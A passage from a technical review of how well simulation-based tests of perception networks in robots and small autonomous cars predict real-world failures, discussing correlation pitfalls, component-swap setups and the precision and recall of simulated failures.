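These figures are hard to interpret because each point in the calculation is a run of one task. If fitting a piece onto a peg is hard in both simulation and reality, and sliding a block is easy in both, R² will be high even for a factor that has no effect. R² mainly measures whether the tasks keep their order, which is different from whether average success rates match. For table texture, the averages in simulation and reality were within 5 points of each other, but R² was only moderate. Correlating the drops from each task's baseline would have been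 more informative.

The contrast between colour and size is clearer evidence. On the real robot, changing the handled object's colour reduced success by 82.6%, while changing its size raised success by 4.34%. Colour was also one of the most harmful factors in simulation, and size mattered less. However, the real trials tested only two alternative versions of each factor, so a different pair of colours could have given quite a different drop.

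### Artificial and real bad weather

For still images, the closest evidence comes from photographs filtered to imitate weather and camera faults. These aren't renders, but the question is still whether models rank in the same order under artificial changes as under real ones. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. All had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather.

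The team applied 15 filters at medium strength to Cityscapes photographs and compared the networks' scores with those on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Depending on how they scored the networks and summarized the filters, the Pearson correlation between artificial and real conditions was between 0.69 and 0.86. Individual filters varied much more:

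| Filter | Real condition | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A filter's name and appearance did not reliably show how well it would predict results in real conditions. Artificial snow looked quite different from real snow, but the networks ranked similarly on both. The frost filter predicted results in real fog better than the fog filter did. The brightness filter matched night poorly, which is less surprising because the standard version makes images lighter. The paper lists about 26 networks for Cityscapes, which would give the fog correlation a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.65. Artificial fog might therefore predict results in real fog better or worse than the single figure indicates.

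The overall correlation may also be due in large part to general ability. If networks' quality in ordinary weather had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores both under the filters and in real bad weather, those two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.76, the figure the team found for its main measure, even if the filter scores contained no other information about performance in bad weather. To test the filters themselves, one would measure how far each network's score falls from its clear-weather level under the filters and in real bad weather, then correlate the two drops.

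*DISPBENCH* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) questions whether filters on rendered scenes can replace filters on photographs. It tested networks that estimate distance by comparing the left and right images from a stereo camera. It applied the same 15 filters to FlyingThings3D, a set of rendered objects flying about at random, and to KITTI, a set of real driving photographs. The STTR network was less robust than the older GWCNet to every filter on photographs, but mainly to artificial weather on renders. The study found no correlation between the average errors on the two datasets and concluded that this rules out simulators such as CARLA and AirSim for possible real-world uses.

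The evidence is far too limited for that. Only two network designs had versions available for both datasets, so their order could only stay the same or reverse. Each design also had different weights for each dataset, so no single model ran on both. FlyingThings3D doesn't resemble a street, and the team didn't test any of the simulators it rejects. The result is still a reason not to assume that a design's robustness on one rendered dataset will carry over to photographs after retraining.

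The argument also assumes that filtered photographs can stand in for real weather, which the segmentation study supports only on average and for a different task. Even if they can here, the conclusion doesn't follow. If results on filtered renders are uncorrelated with results on filtered photographs, and results on filtered photographs correlate at 0.76 with results in real weather, the correlation between filtered renders and real weather could still be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.65. To settle the question, a tester would have to run the same trained networks on photographs of real streets in bad weather and on renders of those streets in the same weather.

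## Whether individual simulated failures recur on real robots and vehicles

An engineer can't tell from a correct ranking of models whether a car that left its lane at one bend in simulation would also leave it there in reality. This is harder to predict than the result for a single photograph, because the vision model steers the car, so each error moves the car and changes the next image.

### How an error grows or washes out

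Suppose a small car is eₜ centimetres from the centre of its lane at step t. At each step it steers back by a share k of that distance, while an error in reading the image pushes it b centimetres off course:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ + b.

If k is 20% and b is always 2 cm, the car settles at b/k = 10 cm from the centre and stays in its lane. If b varies at random around zero with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the car's distance from the centre has a standard deviation of only about 3 cm, because each correction removes part of the earlier errors. But if the synthetic look also weakens the network's corrections, so that k falls to 4%, the same constant error of 2 cm carries the car 50 cm off course. Near the edge of the lane, the camera's view may also be unlike any training image. The network may then stop correcting, and the car will drift further from the centre.

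Accuracy on individual images is therefore a poor guide to how the car will drive. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared the small Donkey Car with a simulated copy that had a matching camera, using the three steering networks that Biagiola and colleagues later tested. The networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and reality, but the cars' paths differed. Some of that difference may be measurement error, because the real car had no position sensor. The team estimated its position in the lane from camera images, using a network trained on simulated images that software had made to look real.

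### Swapping one component at a time

A simulated car differs from a real one in what it sees and in how it moves. To find out which difference causes a failure, a tester can replace one simulated part with the real one and repeat the run. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small car in four setups:

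| Setup | Sensor input | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rendered | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Rendered | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real, with rendered obstacles added | Real |
| Real run | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, cameras around the room track the real car 100 times a second, and the simulator renders the view from a virtual car in the same place. The driving software receives that view, and its commands move the real car. If a failure occurs in simulation but not in this setup, the simulated physics probably caused it. If it persists here and disappears only in mixed reality, the rendered surroundings probably caused it.

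The table has no setup that combines real images with simulated movement, because nobody can photograph in advance every position the simulated car might reach. Playing back a recorded drive doesn't solve the problem because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey, a fixed recording can't show how the car's actions would have changed what it saw next.

The driving software has to stay the same in every setup. An engineer interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted that a network may behave differently after developers convert and compress it for a vehicle's own computer. In the small-car study, the same workstation ran the software in all four setups.

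### False alarms and missed failures in the same car

The team tested two driving systems. The first, a camera-based network called Dave-2, learned from 50 laps of real driving in one room, including some in which the car recovered after leaving the track. The second used a depth sensor to find obstacles and a conventional program to plan a path around them. Each system drove past easy obstacles on straight sections, past harder ones on and just after a turn, and around a new track in a different room. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

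| System and track | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
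| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With hard obstacles, the camera system left the track every time in simulation and never in reality. Adding real physics made no difference, but adding real surroundings removed all the failures. The obstacles in that mixed-reality test were still rendered, so their rendering alone can't have caused the failures.

Success rates in a baseline test would not have revealed the problem, because with easy obstacles the same network completed every run on both rendered and real images. Moving the obstacles lowered the success rate from 100% to 0% on renders and did not change it in reality. The difference-in-differences is therefore 100 percentage points, all due to the interaction between rendering and obstacle position. The car's path was an early sign of trouble, since even with easy obstacles the path on renders differed from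 the real one by about half a metre.

In the new room, by contrast, the camera system had no trouble in simulation but failed in all three real runs, after completing 37% of the track on average. The team attributes this to the simulator's unchanging visuals, which hid how different the new room looked from the one in the training images. The team skipped the vehicle-in-the-loop setup there, so moving from simulation to mixed reality changed both the images and the physics. The images are the more likely cause, because the depth-sensor system drove the same track without failing.

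The results were repeatable. If the camera system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, five failures in one and none in the other would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But all five runs used the same trained network on the same track, so they don't show how common such results are with other networks or tracks.

### How much came from perception

Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that perception contributed more to the divergence than actuation, which is how the vehicle responds to commands. They don't give a percentage for each, but their path measurements allow a rough comparison. The table gives the Fréchet distance from the real path in metres. This is roughly the largest gap between two cars, one on each path, that never reverse and adjust their speeds to stay close to each other. It is different from the image measure of the same name described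 earlier.

| System and obstacles | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Camera, hard | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.30 |
| Depth sensor, easy | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Depth sensor, hard | 1.37 | 1.49 | 0.84 |

With hard obstacles, real physics didn't bring the camera system's path any closer to the real one, but adding real surroundings removed about nine-tenths of the difference. With easy obstacles, physics reduced the difference by 0.10 m and images by 0.16 m. A single failure can account for most of the distance, because a run that ends early can have a very different path from a complete one, so these figures aren't a general split between physics and images.

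The depth-sensor system finds obstacles and plans a path in separate steps, which allowed a more direct test. The team bypassed its perception and gave the planner the true positions of the hard obstacles. The real car's failures fell from four in eight runs to none. The simulated car still had none, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 m. So perception caused the real failures, which hadn't appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was unrealistically clean. This is good evidence for separating the causes this way, but it concerns a depth sensor and doesn't show how a camera network responds to renders.

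The small remaining distance is surprising because the simulated car moved quite differently from the real one. It travelled 30% farther on the same throttle commands, and its turning radius in left turns was 0.81 m smaller than the real car's 1.79 m. Yet when both cars steered towards a series of target points, their paths were only 0.07 to 0.13 m apart on most routes and 0.38 m apart in sharp turns. The controller kept comparing the car's position with its target, which corrected most errors in movement. It could not correct a missed obstacle in the same way, because it received no signal that the obstacle was there. A car without such precise position tracking would probably correct its movement less well.

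Mixed reality was the only setup that reproduced the real failures reliably. With the depth sensor and hard obstacles, it produced two collisions and two departures from the track, as in reality. The collisions happened at the same place, and the departures at slightly different ones. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup produced one of each, but the collision involved a different obstacle. Mixed reality has a built-in advantage because most of its image comes from the real camera. Its pictures of obstacles scored 0.93 for structural similarity to the real ones, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.21 for full renders.

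This advantage also limits what mixed reality can show about a particular object. A tester who inserts a rendered overturned bus into a real street can rule out a rendered background as the cause of a failure, but not a flaw in the 3D model of the bus. The rendered object can also appear in the wrong place. When the team put two obstacles side by side 1.6 m from the car, the rendered ones overlapped poorly with the real ones in the camera image.

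The study used a small car, simple tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic, which the team acknowledges may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators.

### A rover with noise in its camera images

Tests on a few tracks can show why simulated failures recur or disappear, but not how often. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested more cases in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*. A network used images from a front-facing camera to steer a small rover around a track marked with coloured tape. They added up to ten small circular patches of random noise to every image and used an evolutionary search to find arrangements that changed the steering a lot while covering few pixels.

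The search produced 600 arrangements. The team chose 60 for the real rover: 30 that had made it leave the track in simulation and 30 that had not. They ran each arrangement once on the rover and compared the result with two simulated runs, because the simulator's results varied. This gives 120 comparisons:

| | Real rover fails | Real rover passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover fails | 58 | 3 | 61 |
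| Simulated rover passes | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulation showed a failure, a precision of 0.95. The simulation caught 58 of the 86 real failures, a recall of 0.67. The 28 comparisons it missed cover between 14 and 28 arrangements, each of which looked harmless in at least one simulated run but made the real rover fail. If we count each arrangement once, 43 of the 60 made the real rover fail, and the 95% interval for recall runs from about 0.52 to 0.79.

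The high precision is less impressive than it looks, because 72% of all the arrangements failed on the real rover. It is more informative to compare the rover's failure rate after a simulated failure, 95%, with its rate after a simulated pass, 47%. The simulation was useful for choosing what to test, but a simulated pass was very weak evidence of safety.

The recall also depends on the team's decision to test equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, as in the earlier predictive-value example. In a typical run of the search, 70% of the arrangements failed in simulation. With the same two failure rates, recall would be about 0.82 at that share and about 0.18 if only 10% failed. The second figure is probably too low for ordinary conditions, because even the arrangements that passed came from a search for disruptive noise, and many may have been close to causing a failure.

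The two tests also differed in their tracks and in how they defined failure, so we can't attribute all the missed failures to differences in images or physics. The simulated track was a large oval with long straight sections, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns. The team used different tracks deliberately, to see whether the results would hold on another layout, but the harder track may have caused some of the extra failures. The simulated rover failed when it was too far from the centre of the track, while the real one failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the line was out of the camera's view. To separate these causes, a tester would have to build the simulated track in the laboratory and use one definition of failure for both tests.

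The software added the same noise patches to rendered and real images, so the renderer did not have to draw them. The renderer does have to draw changes to scene factors such as pose, lighting or material, and drawing them badly could cause extra false alarms. The rover's results are therefore evidence about simulated failures in general, but its precision may be too high an estimate for failures found by changing the scene.

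The severity of the failures carried over to some extent. Arrangements that made the simulated rover fail early also tended to make the real one fail early, with a correlation of 0.62. The paper bases this on 27 arrangements that failed in both settings, which would give a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.81. (The table implies at least 29, so the paper's counts don't quite agree.)

### Why missed failures are often the bigger problem

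A simple model shows how precision and recall can differ. Suppose a system fails a simulated test when its margin is below zero, and its margins across a set of tests are spread evenly from −1 to 4. Then 20% of the tests fail in simulation. If reality is harder and lowers every margin by 0.5, 30% fail in reality. Every simulated failure recurs, so precision is 100%, but simulation catches only two thirds of the real failures, so recall is 67%. If instead the synthetic look lowers every simulated margin by 0.5, the real margins are 0.5 higher and only 10% of the tests fail in reality. Simulation catches all of these failures, so recall is 100%, but only half of the simulated failures recur, so precision is 50%.

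Simulators often make the task easier by leaving things out. Engineers interviewed by Song and colleagues said that simplified scenes may omit objects or effects that matter on the road. Sohail and colleagues list sensor noise, friction and lighting among the possible causes of the failures their simulation missed. The depth-sensor car is a clearer case, because its failures disappeared when it no longer had to detect the obstacles. Recall therefore tends to be the lower figure when a system copes well with simulated input and the simulator leaves out real difficulties. It also falls when simulated failures are rare, as in the predictive-value example.

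Simulated failures are more likely to be false alarms when the renders are crude and the network has trained only on photographs. On the track with hard obstacles, the camera car failed five times in simulation and never in reality, so precision was zero and recall was undefined because there were no real failures to find. A pose search on plain grey backgrounds, like the one by Alcorn and colleagues, carries a similar risk. But crude renders don't always make a test too hard, since the same network passed in the new room in the same simulator and then failed in reality. Requiring a failure to appear in two simulators can remove some false alarms, but it can't reveal failures that neither simulator shows.

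Whether simulation overstates or understates failures can also depend on how the tester provokes them. In Stocco and colleagues' comparison, which covered 642 simulated runs, corrupted images caused more failures, and more serious ones, in reality than in simulation. But simulated images were much easier than real ones to attack with adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered to mislead a network, and the resulting failures did not correlate with those of the real car. This may be because an attack relies on fine details of the image, which a real camera changes from one moment to the next. A tester who searches hard for failures in renders should therefore expect more false alarms than one who applies ordinary blur or noise.

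If missed failures are the main concern, the tester needs to repeat some of the tests the network passed in simulation on the real machine. The network's uncertainty can help choose which ones. Stocco and colleagues measured uncertainty by running each image through the network many times, with different parts switched off at random, and recording how much the steering angle varied. They report that using this uncertainty from the simulated runs could halve the number of physical tests. A tester should still include a few passed tests with low uncertainty, since the network can be wrong on those too.

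### What the driving industry reports

Few studies compare pass and fail results in simulation with those in the real world. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, 56 concern camera perception, more than any other topic. Across the whole survey, 107 studies compared sensor data or the output of perception software, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 reported pass rates or how often a human had to take over. Many studies show that simulated images resemble real ones, or that a detector performs similarly on both, without showing that a car would pass or fail the same tests.

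The survey says the missing evidence must show that a difference in the sensor data changes the car's behaviour, and that this change alters the test result. Even a slight delay can decide whether a car brakes in time. The survey calls missed failures "false confidence" and recommends reporting them separately from false alarms, with a full table of simulated and real results. The rover study provides such a table, but only for one network and one task.

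Song and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. Participants considered perception particularly difficult to test because many conditions affect it and its errors carry over into planning and control. Two of them described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce faithfully. A simulator that is good enough for testing path planning may therefore be unsuitable for testing perception. Some participants were hopeful about newer methods such as Gaussian splatting, but said that materials, reflections and deformation remain difficult. Seven of the nine were existing contacts of the researchers, and the study relies on interviews rather than test records. It therefore shows what some practitioners worry about, but not how often simulated tests give them misleading results.

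One tester also described serious failures on real vehicles that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce, even under identical conditions. A simulated failure that doesn't recur in a few real runs may therefore still be a real problem. The small car with the depth sensor failed in half of its real runs with hard obstacles. At that rate, one run would miss the problem half the time, three runs would miss it about one time in eight, and five would miss it about 3% of the time. Rarer failures would need many more runs.
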